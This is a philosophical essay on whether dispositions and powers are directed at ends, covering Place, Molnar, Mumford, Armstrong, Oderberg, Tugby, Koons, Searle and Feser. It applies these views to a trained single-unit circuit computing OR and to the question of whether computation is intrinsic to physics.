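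Alan Hájek writes in *Minkish dispositions* that this refutation was folklore for decades before Martin published it. David Lewis soon replied in *Finkish Dispositions*, where he traces the problem to the fact that a stimulus can itself give an object the disposition to respond to it.

Mumford uses Martin's electro-fink example against Place. Directedness needs an explanation, and the obvious one is that a disposition is directed at what would happen under test. If Martin is right, being disposed to do something cannot consist in what would happen, and Place has no explanation of directedness.

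Place (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical: a reply to Mumford*, answers that Martin relies on the wrong kind of conditional. Place says that ascriptions of dispositions are causal conditionals, which do not have the form "If p then q". A natural way to develop this reply is to say that someone who calls a wire live presumably means that contact would produce a current through the wire in its present condition. This is false of the dead wire, because contact leads to a current only after the device changes the wire. It is true of the live wire, even with the reversed device attached, so the conditional agrees with the disposition in both cases.

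But the phrase "in its present condition" needs an explanation, and explaining it as "while it is live" would be circular. For a wire, we can instead cite its connection to a power supply, much as Lewis cites a property inside the object in his repair. For an electron with no parts, the only property we can cite may be the charge itself, which would make the explanation circular again.

In *Unfinkable dispositions*, Toby Handfield argues that dispositions without any localized causal basis may not be open to interference of this kind, and that the simple conditional analysis may therefore succeed for them. A device that makes a wire live has to alter something in the wire, but if an electron's charge depends on nothing further, a device could not alter anything in the electron without removing the electron itself. If basic powers are like this, Place would have his explanation for them, where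 he needs it most. The sceptic could also welcome this result, because it might show that an electron's directedness is only a fact about how it would move.

Even if Place's reply fails, Martin's case does not show that dispositions lack direction. Schrenk points out that the counterexamples came from philosophers who think dispositions are real and irreducible. Martin concluded that being live is a property of a wire in its own right, which no conditional captures. He also wrote of the "what-forness" of powers.

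Molnar also rejects the conditional test, for a different reason. Some powers manifest at random or continuously, so no stimulus can fill the "if" clause. A radium atom, for example, needs no trigger to decay. In his introduction to Molnar's book, Mumford describes a compromise based on a suggestion by Place. Intentionality would separate powers from other properties, and the conditional would separate words for powers from other words. Molnar's argument also counts against this compromise, since it implies that some words for powers entail no conditional.

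### Directedness in the description

Mumford himself proposes that powers appear directed because of how we describe them. The word "poison," for example, identifies a substance by the effects it can have, so arsenic in a sealed bottle is a poison even if nobody ever swallows any. Yet few people would think that arsenic points toward a death.

Mumford treats "fragile" and "soluble" similarly. His account is functionalist, meaning it identifies a property by its causal role. To call a vase fragile is to say that it has some property that makes it break when struck. The distinction between dispositional and categorical is then between two types of ascription. We can describe a property by its role, as "fragility" does, or by its structure, as "weak molecular bonds" does.

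This account can explain the three features Place found in every disposition. The manifestation need not occur, because the vase has the property before the property plays its role. We cannot identify fragility without mentioning breaking, because breaking is part of how we picked the property out. The breaking has no particular time or number of pieces, because the description of the role leaves such details out. Place had already attributed some marks of intentionality to language rather than to the world, and Mumford in effect does the same with the rest.

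Owens (2014), in a doctoral thesis, objects that we do not ascribe a disposition to an object by picking out one of its internal states. For example, someone who calls Ava generous is saying how she tends to act and need not suppose that a single state inside her causes all her gifts. Mumford might reply that the ascription picks out whatever combination of states causes them.

Mumford's account is less convincing for the radium atom. The number of pieces a vase will break into may be unspecified only because the description is incomplete, but no fuller description of the atom would specify when it will decay. This limits his explanation of indeterminacy, but it doesn't establish directedness, because a sceptic can say that the atom has a certain chance of decaying without being aimed at anything.

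A bigger difficulty is that a role needs something to fill it. In the vase, the bonds between molecules fill it, and we can describe them without mentioning breaking. If an electron's charge has some nature apart from what it does, then "the power to repel" describes that nature by its effect, as "poison" describes arsenic. But if charge consists only in repelling and attracting, we have no other way to describe it, so its apparent directedness cannot come from our choice of description. Mumford's explanation therefore works for vases, but it works for electrons only if charge is something more than a power.

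### Properties that point at nothing

Armstrong thinks dispositions are not directed. On his view, a glass's fragility is its molecular structure. The glass has this structure even when nobody is striking it, and the structure and the laws of nature together explain why the glass would break if struck. Charge would likewise be a categorical property that a law connects with attraction and repulsion. Under different laws, the same property could go with different behavior. Matter would therefore not need intentionality, and Armstrong also thinks it would be strange for matter to have it.

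Unlike the charge of panpsychism, this objection does not depend on what we call directedness. If Armstrong is right, neither salt nor an electron is for anything, except in whatever sense the laws they obey already cover. No experiment is likely to settle this. In the introduction to his 2022 book, Bauer accepts that the world would probably look the same whether properties were powers or qualities, and that both views may be compatible with our best science. He prefers powers because he thinks they explain more. If mass by its nature resists acceleration, we can say why massive things behave as they do, whereas Armstrong has to add laws from outside. But "it resists because that is its nature" seems to explain little, and Armstrong could fairly ask what it adds to the law.

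Stephen Barker calls physical intentionality "deeply obscure", a complaint Oderberg also reports. If directedness is a relation between salt and its dissolving, then salt that never dissolves is related to something that doesn't exist. If it is not a relation, we need an account of what it is. Molnar agrees that it cannot be an ordinary relation and calls the notion very difficult. He leaves directedness undefined, so Barker's complaint would apply even if Molnar had never used the word "intentionality".

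But Armstrong has a version of the same problem. A law that like charges repel covers pairs of electrons that never come near each other, so it too concerns outcomes that may never happen. He can say that the law connects kinds of thing and does not need the particular events to exist, but Molnar could then say that a power is directed at a kind of event. Both views need something beyond what actually happens, so obscurity is a poor reason for choosing Armstrong's over Molnar's.

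Followers of the 18th-century philosopher David Hume reject both powers that are tied by nature to their manifestations and laws that bind one property to another. They hold that there are no necessary connections between wholly distinct things, and they object that physical intentionality would fill the world with such connections. On their view, laws only summarize the patterns that events happen to follow. Molnar answers that a power can exist without its manifestation, and he defends the remaining necessity by arguing against Hume's principle itself. Bauer thinks that even Humeans and followers of Armstrong should be open to treating properties as directed, but neither view needs directedness to account for what happens. The case for directed powers therefore depends on which theory explains more, and reasonable people can side with Armstrong or Hume.

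### What the trained unit would still have

The unit that learned OR would behave the same way on any of these views. For Armstrong, the charges on its capacitors and the laws of nature together make it true that its output would go high if someone applied the voltages for (1, 0). For Mumford, the unit has a property that plays that causal role, and this property consists in how its circuits are connected and where the charge is stored. A Humean would appeal to the patterns that circuits follow. Bird can add that the basic properties of the materials are powers. They can all agree that the unit gained a disposition during training and keeps it even when the unit is locked in a cupboard.

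If charge is not directed at anything, then Molnar was wrong that the unit gets directedness from its charged parts, and any end of the unit's own would have to come from somewhere else. The trainer's wish for OR would still be directed, because the sceptics do not deny that wishes are directed.

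## Ends in nature without minds

Defenders and critics of physical intentionality both compare powers with thoughts, but they disagree about how close the resemblance is. Oderberg thinks both sides have overlooked that thoughts and powers resemble each other because both show finality in the scholastic sense. On his view, Place, Molnar and Martin were therefore describing final causes, whether or not they realized it. Hannegan (2018), in *Dispositional Essentialism, Directedness, and Inclination to an End*, also notices the similarity and argues that all three should adopt the scholastic idea openly, partly because it would help them explain how a disposition produces its manifestation.

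If this is right, Mumford's question of whether a fragile vase aims to break misses the point, because the scholastics never thought vases or salt strive for anything. But anyone who revives their idea has to explain what an end is when nobody wants it.

### Specific indifference

Oderberg holds that finality consists in what he calls specific indifference. A power can manifest only within a specific range, and within that range it is indifferent to the circumstances. Salt dissolves in certain liquids, but it doesn't grow leaves or turn into gold in any of them. It dissolves in water whether the water is in a glass or a bucket, and whether someone drops it in today or next year. Circumstances are whatever is inessential to the manifestation, and only experiments can show what those are. For example, a liquid's temperature may determine whether one substance dissolves in it but make no difference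 for another.

Oderberg admits that such examples are trite, but each half of the definition has a purpose. He uses "direction" to mean the limit on a power's range. He says that a power to do anything whatsoever would not be a power, and that even an omnipotent being could not do what is logically impossible. The indifference explains how one power can cover countless possible events without being for any particular one.

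This second point answers an objection Bird made to Molnar. Every actual dissolving happens at a definite time and place, and Bird argued that infinitely many definite outcomes are not the same as one indefinite outcome. Oderberg replies that solubility is a power to dissolve in water, not in this sample or that one, and that the particular dissolvings are ways of exercising it.

Bird also worried that talk of directedness would force us to say that a falling rock is directed at the road below. Oderberg thinks this confuses directedness with direction of travel. Any object with mass falls toward the center of the Earth when it is in the Earth's gravitational field and nothing holds it up. Whether it falls toward a road or a stream depends on what happens to be below it.

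Specific indifference also changes which marks of intentionality matter. Place and Bauer thought it essential that the object of a directed state may never exist. Oderberg answers that some powers are certain to manifest. Mortality is a passive power, a liability to die, and every human being eventually dies. Uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years, so on average half the atoms in a sample will decay in that time. Knowledge is a similar case among mental states, because its object cannot be missing, yet it is as much about its object as hope is. He concludes that the possible absence of the object cannot be what makes a power or a thought directed.

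He also rejects Martin and Pfeifer's physical example of referential opacity, in which an acid can turn litmus paper into the only pink object at a place but not into the only object there with a certain mass. He compares it to a fallacy that the medieval logician John Buridan discussed: you bought raw meat yesterday, and you ate what you bought, so you ate raw meat. That inference fails because the meat was cooked before you ate it. The inference about the acid similarly overlooks an earlier state of the object, since the paper had that mass before the acid touched it and nothing can turn a thing into what it already is.

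### Why an end is not a hidden push

Oderberg argues that it would explain nothing to treat a final cause as a little agent inside a thing that makes it act, as people often imagine. He calls this imaginary agent a "fininculus", by analogy with a homunculus. If salt dissolved because an agent inside it made it dissolve in water, that agent would have to produce this effect and not others. It would therefore need an end of its own, and so another agent inside it, and so on forever.

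So a final cause cannot be another efficient cause. Oderberg holds that efficient causes depend on final causes. Beta particles can pass through a sheet of paper but not a sheet of lead, and he thinks the only possible explanation is that they are ordered to some effects and not to others.

The regress argument works against the little agent, but the claim about beta particles needs more support. Armstrong's laws would also explain why the lead stops the particles. He could accept every fact about salt that Oderberg mentions, including that it never grows leaves, without calling dissolving an end. Oderberg acknowledges that his account assumes powers are real and is therefore incompatible with Armstrong's view. So specific indifference is a good account of directedness if there are powers, but it gives Armstrong little reason to believe in them.

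If a final cause is not an event or an agent, Oderberg tentatively suggests, it could be a higher-order property, meaning one that governs other properties. On this view, salt has the property of being directed to dissolution in water, which governs how its composition and structure behave when water is present. This final cause is the reason salt dissolves, but it does not act on the salt, and it is not a reason in the sense in which a person has a reason to put salt on a salad. It belongs to the essence of salt, which is its formal cause.

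Not every power has to be essential in this way. An object that happens to be red has the power to reflect light of a certain wavelength, and it would lose that power if someone painted it blue. Oderberg says this power is still directed because it derives from a power the object has by its nature, the power to reflect whatever wavelength corresponds to its color.

### What thinking adds

If salt and thinkers both have ends, something else must distinguish them. Molnar chose consciousness, while Oderberg chooses abstraction, which is thinking of a thing in some ways and not in others. Suppose Fred is thinking about how birds fly and ignoring how they reproduce. If he had thought about their nests instead, he would still have been thinking about birds. So what Fred thinks about birds can vary, as well as when and where he thinks it.

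Salt dissolves in water only when water molecules break the bonds between its ions. It cannot dissolve as sugar does, where the water separates whole molecules that stay intact. Salt also dissolves in other liquids, which might suggest that a single power can have several kinds of manifestation, but Oderberg replies that salt dissolves in each specific liquid by only one process. By contrast, even a thought as narrow as "Marilyn Monroe is Norma Jeane Mortenson" leaves out everything else about her, and anyone who can think it can go on to think that the fact is surprising or little known.

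Abstraction also explains why reports of thoughts are opaque, since a person can think of George Eliot without thinking of her as Mary Ann Evans. Place attributed this opacity to quotation. Oderberg does not deny that quotation is involved, but points out that only a creature that can think of things in certain ways has anything to quote.

Oderberg adds that physical intentionalists are wrong to compare thoughts with powers such as solubility. When Fred thinks about birds, he is exercising his power to think, so the counterpart in salt is its dissolving, not its solubility. Place could answer that wishes and beliefs often persist while nobody is attending to them, just as solubility persists while the salt is not dissolving. Oderberg accepts that some mental states are like this but considers it arbitrary to rest the whole comparison on them.

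A materialist will object that Fred's thought is a process in his brain, and that neurons have no more freedom than salt. Oderberg replies only that abstraction is so evident that the materialist must explain it. This leaves the nature of thought unsettled, but the argument about salt does not depend on it. Oderberg sums up his view on whether physical intentionality exists with a Latin phrase meaning "not strictly speaking, but in a way".

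### A relation outside space and time

The philosopher Matthew Tugby tries to explain directedness as a relation, even though an unused power seems to have nothing to be related to. His example in *Platonic Dispositionalism* (2013) is a sugar cube that spends its whole existence in the driest part of a desert.

His solution uses universals, which are properties understood as single things that many objects share. Two sugar cubes, for example, have the very same solubility rather than two similar ones. The relation can then hold between solubility itself and dissolving itself. The cube in the desert has solubility, which is related to dissolving, even if that cube never dissolves.

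This works only if the universal of dissolving exists. Followers of Aristotle usually hold that universals exist only in the things that have them. Tugby tests this view with his grandmother's vase. If nothing in the history of the world ever broke, there would be no universal of breaking, so fragility would have nothing to be related to and the vase would not be fragile. Yet only the vase's surroundings would have changed, and fragility seems to belong to the vase itself. Tugby concludes that people who believe in irreducible powers should accept Platonism, the view that universals exist outside space and time whether or not anything ever has them. He does not claim that Platonism is true.

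One alternative he considers is that each disposition has a higher-order property of having a certain manifestation. He objects first that this requires a new property for every disposition, whereas the Platonist needs only one relation for all of them. He admits that this is inconclusive, since the Platonist also has to believe in a realm outside space and time. His more serious objection is that the higher-order property would itself refer to a manifestation that may not exist, so it would raise the same puzzle. If someone could explain how a higher-order property can be directed at something that doesn't exist, the same explanation should work for the disposition itself, and the extra property would be unnecessary.

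Oderberg replies that the higher-order property is a principle, belonging to the essence of salt, by which salt operates as it does, and not just a label for a type of outcome. He thinks the puzzle about things that don't exist arises only for someone who assumes that directedness is a relation. People need sounds in order to hear, but they would still have the power of hearing if there were no sounds. Similarly, salt needs water in order to dissolve, but it would still be soluble if there were no water.

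He then turns to difficulties with the Platonist's view. Tugby counts a property as intrinsic if having it does not depend on other particular things. Universals are not particular things, so on this definition solubility can be intrinsic to salt even though it consists in a relation to something beyond the salt. Oderberg thinks this definition is gerrymandered.

Oderberg thinks another problem is fatal to the Platonist theory. Salt in a jar and salt that is dissolving both have solubility, and in both cases solubility is related to dissolving. To tell the two cases apart, the Platonist has to say that one relation holds in both and a further relation holds only when salt dissolves. He argues that the Platonist's only way to identify the first relation is to call it directedness, which the theory was supposed to explain.

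"Fatal" seems too strong. A Platonist can distinguish the two cases without mentioning directedness by saying that only the dissolving salt has the property of dissolving. But Oderberg is right that the relation between solubility and dissolving remains unexplained. Calling it the manifestation relation does not tell us why the manifestation of solubility is dissolving and not melting.

Oderberg's own account has a similar gap. When he contrasts it with Platonism, he calls directedness "a first-order, intrinsic feature of the concrete world", although he had earlier suggested that it could be a higher-order property. If directedness is already a feature of ordinary powers, then Tugby was right that the higher-order property is unnecessary. Oderberg can give up that property, because specific indifference does not depend on it.

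So both philosophers include an irreducible directedness in their theories and differ mainly about where to put it. Tugby has since moved toward ends. In *Teleology*, he grounds many cases of goal-directedness in powers and treats teleological properties as irreducible. In *The property of goal-directedness*, he argues that attempts to define a goal by what a system would do in other circumstances face difficulties that closely resemble those of conditional analyses of dispositions. David Builes, in *How to Ground Powers*, considers the view that qualities ground dispositions, argues against Tugby's Platonic version of it, and recommends either Aristotelian properties or none at all.

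One can also treat directedness as basic without going back to the scholastics. Nick Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* explains dispositions as primitive directed states, where "directed" covers more than goals, purposes and design. McKitrick's *Indirect Directness* replies that Kroll leaves too many questions open to account for directedness. One could make the same objection to Oderberg, who claims only to have made directedness partly less mysterious.

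### The electron and the dishwasher

Specific indifference explains what an end is, but not whose end it is. In *Design and Teleology*, the American philosopher Robert Koons contrasts two kinds of end. He holds that a dishwasher's end, washing dishes, is external because it depends on the intentions of its designers and users. The end of a human action, such as walking for one's health, is immanent, meaning it belongs to the action itself.

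He thinks ends of this second kind exist throughout nature. To have the power to produce an effect E in circumstances C, he writes, is to have the transition from C to E as one of one's natural functions. An electron has the power to repel other electrons, so repelling them is one of its functions, and no one had to intend it. Another of his examples is the tendency of material substances to reach a common temperature.

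Koons also uses powers to explain what a thing is supposed to do. On his account, a substance is supposed to produce effect E in circumstances C if and only if its nature includes a power to do so. Powers that operate by chance raise a problem, since a thing might have both a power to produce E in C and a power not to. One of his answers is that such a thing is supposed to do both and will necessarily fail at one of them. Another is that the two powers must belong to slightly different circumstances.

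The main rival view is that functions come from natural selection, a theory Ruth Millikan developed in detail. Roughly, a heart is supposed to pump blood because pumping helped earlier hearts, and so the animals that had them, to survive and reproduce. Koons objects with a thought experiment by Alexander Pruss, in which friendly aliens remove every organism from a copy of Earth at the moment of death and take it to a private universe, where it lives forever and has as many descendants as possible. No organism then reproduces more than another, so there is no natural selection, and on Millikan's view no heart there has a function. Yet life on that planet has gone exactly as it has here. Koons finds it absurd that a heart's function could depend on events that never affect it. A defender of Millikan could reply that only offspring born on the planet should count, but would then have to explain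 why.

Koons's own account seems to allow too many functions. A heart has the power to make a thumping sound as well as the power to pump blood. If every power brings a function with it, then hearts are supposed to thump. Koons can say that only pumping belongs to the animal's nature, but then the nature determines the function, and having the power is not enough.

The dishwasher raises the same problem. If someone loads it and presses the button, it produces clean dishes, which looks like a transition from C to E, so Koons needs a reason not to count this as a natural function. For living things, he requires powers that belong to the whole organism and are more than the combined powers of its particles. If a dishwasher has no such powers, the only natural functions in it are those of its materials, and washing dishes is an end for its users.

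### A transistor's indifference

Oderberg does not apply specific indifference to circuits in *Finality revived*, but his idea can be extended to them. A transistor in the unit that learned OR has a narrow range, since it can only switch, and within that range it is indifferent to what the rest of the circuit is doing. It responds to its gate voltage in the same way whether the stored weights make the unit compute AND or OR, just as salt dissolves in the same way in a glass or a bucket. The difference between AND and OR is a circumstance for the transistor, so OR is not one of its ends.

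OR could still be an end of the whole unit, even though the unit consists of transistors and other parts that are equally indifferent, because a whole can have a narrower range than any of its parts. For example, a sodium ion is indifferent to whether it is in a salt crystal or a nerve cell, yet Oderberg attributes to salt a power with a definite range.

The unit's range depends on whether we include the charges that store its weights. There are 16 possible functions from two inputs, each 0 or 1, to one output. By changing the weights and the bias, a trainer can make the unit compute 14 of the 16. One it cannot compute is "exactly one input is 1", because its weighted sum would have to meet all of these conditions:

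- b ≤ 0, so that (0, 0) gives 0
- w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1
- w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, so that (1, 1) gives 0

Adding the two conditions in the second line gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is not positive, −b is at least 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > 0, which contradicts the last line. The other function the unit cannot compute is the opposite one, "both inputs are the same". Without its stored charges, then, the unit can compute exactly 14 functions but is not directed at any one of them more than the others, so OR is no more its end than AND is.

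Once training has set the weights and the bias for OR, the unit loses this indifference, but it is still indifferent to who applies the input voltages, when, and why. By Oderberg's definition, it now seems to have a power with its own range, at least if we describe that power in terms of voltages and leave aside the decision to count a high voltage as 1.

Whether OR is an end of "the silicon" therefore depends on what we mean by that. If we mean the material, OR is not its end, because silicon has the same nature in sand, where it computes nothing. If we mean the charged device, the indifference of its transistors does not rule out OR as its end.

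Someone who follows Oderberg could object that the charges are only a circumstance, since a technician could remove them without changing what silicon is. But Oderberg counts a red object's power to reflect red light as directed because it derives from a power the object has by nature, even though the object can lose its color without ceasing to be what it is. The unit's power may derive in a similar way from the power of its materials to conduct according to whatever charges are present. It would then be directed too, even though the unit only happens to have it.

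This comparison works only if the unit is a single thing, as a red apple is, because Oderberg means his account mainly for material substances. If the unit is only an arrangement of separate substances, each substance has its own ends, none of which is OR, and OR describes only what they do together. Koons's account depends on the same condition, because a unit without a nature of its own is like the dishwasher. We cannot determine from specific indifference whether the unit has such a nature. That depends on the distinction between substances and artifacts, which Feser draws using the vine and the hammock.

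## Feser's case that a computer's ends are imposed

Feser holds that a computer has no nature of its own, so any purpose it has comes from people. His first main reason is Aristotle's contrast between natural things and products of craft. His second comes from Searle, who is not an Aristotelian but thinks that a machine computes only in relation to someone who treats it as computing.

### Vines, hammocks and heaps

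In *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, Feser (2023) describes three ways to tell a natural substance from an artifact and applies each to Tarzan's hammock.

A thing's changes and stability can come from within it or from outside. A liana vine sinks roots, draws up water and grows toward the forest canopy because of what goes on inside it. A hammock that Tarzan makes from living vines keeps its shape only as long as he goes on pruning them and retying the ones that come loose.

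We can also ask whether a thing's powers amount to more than the powers of its parts. Feser thinks the vine's do, because it can do things that no sum of the powers of its cells, molecules and atoms would include. He says the hammock's powers reduce to those of the vines together with Tarzan's intention to use them as a hammock.

Finally, we can ask whether the thing's end is natural, like the vine's growth, or imposed, like the hammock's use as a bed.

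Feser regards these tests as closely related. The vine has its ends because of its substantial form, and it reaches them by exercising its powers. With the hammock, the end comes first. Tarzan wants somewhere to nap, so he chooses knots that let the vines hold his weight.

The view that the hammock reduces to vines plus an intention combines a claim about what the vines can do with a claim about what they are for. Tarzan's intention affects only what they are for, since the tied vines would hold up a man or a fallen branch whatever he had in mind. Someone could therefore agree that the hammock has no new power and still think, as Molnar did about wholes in general, that the vines have a joint power directed at holding things up.

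Feser's third category, the aggregate, covers things that are neither substances nor artifacts. An aggregate is a collection whose powers reduce to those of its members and which nobody arranged for an end. Suppose Tarzan forgets about his hammock, the vines die, and the hammock falls in a tangle. The liana vines and the hammock no longer exist, and what remains is an aggregate of bits of fiber. If the heap happens to stop water from flowing between the trees, it behaves like a dam, but it isn't one, because neither people nor beavers built it for that purpose.

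In this story the vines die, the knots come undone and Tarzan stops intending anything at about the same time, so it doesn't show what Feser thinks of a hammock that stays intact after Tarzan forgets it. That case would be more useful here, since a computer could outlast everyone who knew what it was for. Feser describes an artifact as one or more natural substances that someone has arranged to realize an end, which suggests the forgotten hammock would still be a hammock because of how it was made.

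Feser compares these categories with Searle's distinction about meaning. Your thought that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has intrinsic intentionality, because its meaning does not come from anything else. The English sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has only derived intentionality, because without the conventions of English it would mean no more than a random string of letters. Dark clouds "mean" rain in an even looser sense. People who know that such clouds usually bring rain infer that it is coming, and speak as if the clouds had a message. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and does not count it as real intentionality.

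| | Built in | Borrowed from a mind | Only apparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of physical things | substance: a living vine | artifact: a hammock | aggregate: a heap that acts like a dam |
| Meaning | intrinsic: a thought | derived: a sentence | as-if: dark clouds |

Feser thinks the rows match because ends and meanings are both forms of directedness. Only meaning has to be mental. A vine, for example, has no mind but is directed at growing upward. Oderberg connects powers and thoughts in a similar way. Computers belong in the middle column of both rows because their ends, and any meaning in their symbols, come from their makers and users. Human beings are substances, so Feser calls it a category mistake to think that the human mind is literally a computer.

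Feser finds support for the parallel between ends and meaning in an opponent, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett argues that physical facts do not determine what a thought means and that, since there are no other facts, nothing does. For the same reasons, he thinks, nothing determines whether the heart is for pumping blood. Feser agrees that these two conclusions go together, and he accepts that physical facts alone leave meaning open. But he finds it incoherent to conclude that our thoughts have no definite meaning, or that hearts have no definite function. The parallel shows at most that someone who gives up intrinsic ends may have to give up intrinsic meaning as well, which leaves open which philosopher is right.

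### Searle on symbols and physics

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argues against the idea that scientists could discover that the brain is a computer. He begins with Alan Turing's definition of computing, in which a machine follows a program that tells it when to rewrite a 0 as a 1, or a 1 as a 0, and when to move along its tape. A real computer has no 0s and 1s inside it, only things that people can treat as 0s and 1s, and almost anything can play that role. Writers whom Searle quotes mention voltages, cog positions, water in pipes, trained pigeons, and a cat that strains at its leash and pulls open a gate.

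A carburetor can also consist of different materials, such as brass or steel. But what makes something a carburetor is a physical effect, and pigeons cannot produce it. What makes something a computer, on Turing's definition, is that its states count as symbols. Searle's argument then goes as follows:

1. The standard definition of computation is syntactic, meaning that it defines computing as the manipulation of symbols.
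2. Physics does not define symbols. Every symbol is physically something, such as a voltage or a mark on paper, but no physical feature makes two things the same symbol.
3. So nobody discovers computation in a physical system. People assign it to the system when they use, program or interpret its states as symbols.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain, or anything else, is intrinsically a digital computer.

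Searle describes computation as observer-relative and compares it to being a chair. Explorers might find a chair-shaped rock they could sit on, but they could not find a natural object that was functioning as a chair before anyone had used or regarded it as one. Similarly, Searle accepts that a pattern of events in the brain might exactly match the steps of some program, but says that calling the pattern a computation adds an interpretation to it.

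Searle separates this argument from a more notorious one. If computing requires only that someone could describe a thing in 0s and 1s, then the wall behind him is running WordStar, an old word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program. Searle thinks a stricter definition that required the right causal relations between states could probably block this result. He does not think it would answer the four-step argument, since someone would still have to assign a computational role to the states.

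We often explain what computers do by their programs, which seems to count against this view. For example, we say that a key has one effect because the machine is running one text editor and not another. Searle answers that such explanations cite only the physics of the machine and the intentions of whoever programmed it. He compares them to explaining why a book opens with a remark about happy families by saying that it is Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. His answer has the same form as Feser's account of the hammock. Without the user's intentions, only the materials and their powers remain.

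Searle aims his argument at the brain because the brain has no user to interpret it. He doesn't think this problem arises for a computer from a shop, because its user supplies the interpretation. Under his argument, we can still say that the unit described earlier computes OR, as long as we add that it does so because engineers count a high voltage as 1.

### An assignment that someone has made

The weak point is the move from the second step to the third. Preston points out in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that a property can lie outside physics without depending on anyone. As far as anyone knows, being a pump does not reduce to purely physical properties, yet a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone regards it as a pump. Searle himself says that hearts intrinsically pump. He could answer that pumps, like carburetors, are defined by a physical effect, but his argument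 would then depend on the special nature of symbols, and the contrast between physics and everything else would add nothing to it.

Preston also thinks "observer-relative" is the wrong term, because whether a machine computes depends on what its designers did, not on whether anyone is watching it. At some basic level, the designers must have matched the device's electrical states with 0s and 1s. They could have matched 1 with a voltage and 0 with no voltage, or the reverse, as long as they were consistent. The machine does not stop being a computer when people change their minds about it, just as a chair that nobody ever sits in is still a chair.

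Feser compares computation to money. A piece of paper either is or isn't currency, but which it is depends on what a central bank official once decided. Two countries could issue identical notes, one worth a dollar and the other five pounds. In his view, computers literally compute, but they do so because of a decision rather than their nature.

In *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, Endicott (1996) questions several of Searle's arguments and remarks that some ways of treating a thing may be correct. It is correct, for example, to treat the people at a conference as adults. Preston replies that matching voltages with digits is arbitrary in a way that treating an adult as an adult is not. This seems right about the digits, but much else is not arbitrary, since relabeling doesn't change which input voltages produce which output voltage.

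Preston's version suits Feser better than Searle's own. It explains how a computer's function can come from people and still be definite, so that its present users may get it wrong. It also fits the trained unit, because the engineers had decided what counted as a 1 before the trainer presented any examples, and training changed the weights but not that decision.

### From Searle back to Aristotle

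Feser thinks Searle has shown something wrong with modern ideas about matter. *Aristotle, Searle, and computation in Nova et Vetera* (Feser 2016) gives the opening of his paper "From Aristotle to John Searle and Back Again", which defends two claims that seem to contradict each other. The first is that Searle's critics have not answered him and cannot. The second is that scientists are tracking what Dennett calls "real patterns" when they describe natural processes in terms of information, algorithms and software.

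Feser blames the contradiction on an assumption both sides share, that matter has no formal or final causes. Galileo, Descartes, Boyle and Newton taught people to think of matter this way, and Feser calls the outlook the mechanical philosophy. If matter contains no ends, any end must come from a mind, and a process can be a computation only if someone makes it one. Searle would then be right, and the biologist who finds instructions in DNA would only be projecting them onto it. Feser thinks the biologist has found something real, so he concludes that matter does have formal and final causes.

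Feser argues that an algorithm requires an end. A critic's web page, Stablecross's *Notes on Feser's "From Aristotle..."*, quotes some of his reasons from the body of the paper. An algorithm has to have an outcome, and its instructions are oriented toward that goal. Programmers also distinguish bugs from features, and a bug is a failure to do what the program is supposed to do. In an office computer, the programmer's purposes account for this distinction, but Feser says there are no such purposes behind natural information. If there are real errors in nature, something in nature must set the standard they fail to meet.

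The argument's force comes from the errors rather than the patterns, because Searle has already accepted that patterns in the brain may match a program. Someone who thinks a cell can literally miscopy its DNA needs to say what the cell was supposed to do.

Stablecross answers that bugs and features appear only when someone imposes a view of what a system should be doing. This is consistent but concedes to Searle that the computation is not there until someone looks. Feser's opponents have a more promising reply in Millikan's theory that functions come from natural selection. The standard for what a system should do would then come from its history, with no final causes. Feser anticipates this reply. According to Monte Ransome Johnson's review of *Aristotle's Revenge* in the University of Notre Dame's online review journal, Feser holds in the book that natural selection is itself teleological.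 His argument about computation therefore depends on an older argument about evolution, and someone who thinks selection explains functions without ends has little reason to accept the argument about computation.

*Aristotle's Revenge* (2019) covers the same material in section 5.5, "Is computation intrinsic to physics?". The contents list from its publisher, Editiones Scholasticae, shows the same order, from the computational paradigm to Searle's critique to "Aristotle and computationalism". Johnson reports that Feser answers yes to the question in the section's title. Johnson calls the last part interesting and does not criticize it, but some of his complaints about the rest of the book bear on it.

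One objection is that Feser defines the mechanical picture only negatively, as the denial of whatever Aristotelians believe about nature. His argument from Searle requires a choice between that picture and Aristotle's. But Mumford and Bird fit neither, since they believe in real dispositions and deny that dispositions are directed at anything. A follower of Bird might say that a genome computes because of the powers of its parts, with no ends involved. She would not be a mechanist in Feser's sense, but she would still have to explain errors. Stablecross makes a cruder version of this objection, calling the choice a false dilemma.

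Johnson also objects to the way Feser argues. In many of the book's proofs, Feser tries to show that anyone who denies an Aristotelian principle contradicts himself. Aristotle ranked indirect proofs of this kind below direct ones, partly because their premises do not explain their conclusions. The argument about computation is also indirect. Even if it works, it shows that something in a genome makes its instructions real but does not explain how a form or an end does that.

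Johnson mainly criticizes the book for containing very little Aristotle. Its bibliography lists only one work by Aristotle, an English translation of the *Physics*, and Feser ignores most of the scholarship on Aristotle and modern science. Johnson would rather call the position Thomistic, after the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. That criticism matters to the book's title, but it doesn't make Feser's claims about genomes or laptops any less likely to be true.

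A reader raised a better objection in the comments on *Science, computers, and Aristotle* (Feser 2017). What a robot does depends on the voltages in its memory, but not on the exact path of each atom. We can therefore pick out the states that carry information by their effects, without mentioning an observer. The reader took the idea from a passage by the philosopher David Chalmers that Feser's paper discusses. It identifies which physical differences matter, but it does not determine which of them is a 1 or when the robot has made a mistake. Searle would say that only an assignment can settle which is a 1, and Feser that only an end can settle what counts as a mistake.

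### Why a genome might compute and a laptop might not

In the same 2017 post, Feser says that people who think the brain, the genome or the universe is a kind of computer are Aristotelians without knowing it. This seems hard to reconcile with his view that a computer is only an artifact. If nature is full of forms and ends, it is unclear why a computer should lack them.

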